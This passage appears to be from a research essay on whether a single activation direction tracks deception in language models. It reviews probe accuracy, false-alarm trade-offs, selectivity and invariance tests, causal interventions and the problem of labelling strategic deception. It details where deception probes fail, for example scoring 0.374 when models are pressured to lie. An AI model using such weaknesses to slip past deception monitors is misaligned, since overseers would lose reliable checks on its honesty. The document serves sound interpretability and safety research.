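| Use | Changing the activity changes whether the model deceives, but leaves its knowledge and other abilities alone | Deception continues unchanged, and no other component has compensated |
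| Possible error | The direction is sometimes active without deception, and the model then acts as if there were deception | Nothing could count as the activity being wrong |
| Uniqueness | New data and repeated training lead back to the same direction, or to the same small set of directions | Unrelated directions do equally well |

There is already good evidence that a direction in a model's activations can respond to falsification. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification with an AUC of 0.979. AUC is the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. But the probe caught only 56.8% of the falsified runs when it was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to 1%. If 100 of 100,000 runs involved falsification, and the 2% rate applied to whole runs, the probe would catch about 57 of them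 and wrongly flag about 2,000 others. The researchers also took the activations from GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed records of what Gemini had done. The direction therefore responds to accounts of falsification, and may not respond in the same way when GLM itself falsifies something.

The evidence on selectivity is worse. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on examples that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one test, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", used the wrong brackets, while the incorrect answer, "[11]", used the right ones. A probe that tracked obedience to instructions would label the incorrect answer true and the correct one false. The other two tests separated truth from how likely the model was to give an answer, and from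 the beliefs of a character the model was playing. All eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three, so better training examples can help, but probes may still confuse truth with other properties that nobody has tested.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found little invariance. They trained 2,000 probes to tell whether a model had been told to pretend to be honest or deceptive. The wording of those instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. A probe trained with the standard wording scored 0.984 on one set of deceptive examples but 0.374 on another, where the model was under pressure to lie. Choosing a probe to suit each kind of deception raised the average score across ten sets from 0.689 to 0.797, though the researchers picked the best probes after seeing the results.

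A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, so the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The information may still be there, since reversing the probe's scores would give 0.626. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes a similar point about truth probes and recommends testing one fixed direction in every condition alongside probes retrained for each. If only the retrained probes succeed, the model carries the information in each condition, but no single direction has been shown to represent it in all of them.

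Natarajan and colleagues' results also count against there being a single deception direction. They trained and tested a separate probe on each of ten sets of examples, and nine of the probes scored at least 0.993. A researcher who had seen only one of these sets could easily have believed that she had found the only deception direction.

These tests read the model's activations without changing them, so they don't show whether the model uses the information they detect. Williams and colleagues describe work on truth in which researchers also intervened on a model's activations to check that the parts they had identified affected its outputs. The same approach could work for deception, but the researcher would have to check that the intervention had not simply made the model less knowledgeable or less willing to answer.

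Whether a direction can be in error is the hardest part to test. If a probe flags an honest answer, the researcher may have mislabelled the direction. The direction itself can be in error only if the model uses it to track deception. For example, it might become active when the model reads an honest email and lead the model to warn the user about a scam.

To recognise such errors, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have enough of these for *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be following a learned reflex, and one that lies in a fictional scenario may only be playing a part. Some prompts also seem to change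 what a model treats as true, so that a false answer is arguably honest.

Smith and colleagues compare the reflex problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can run similar tests on a model by changing what the other person in a conversation seems to know and checking whether the model's answers change as deception would require.

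The researcher can do all this without a general definition of a feature because she can specify her direction exactly, as a list of numbers. In Williams and colleagues' terms, she has identified the vehicle but not the content. For this claim, she needs a clear account of deception more urgently than a definition of a feature.
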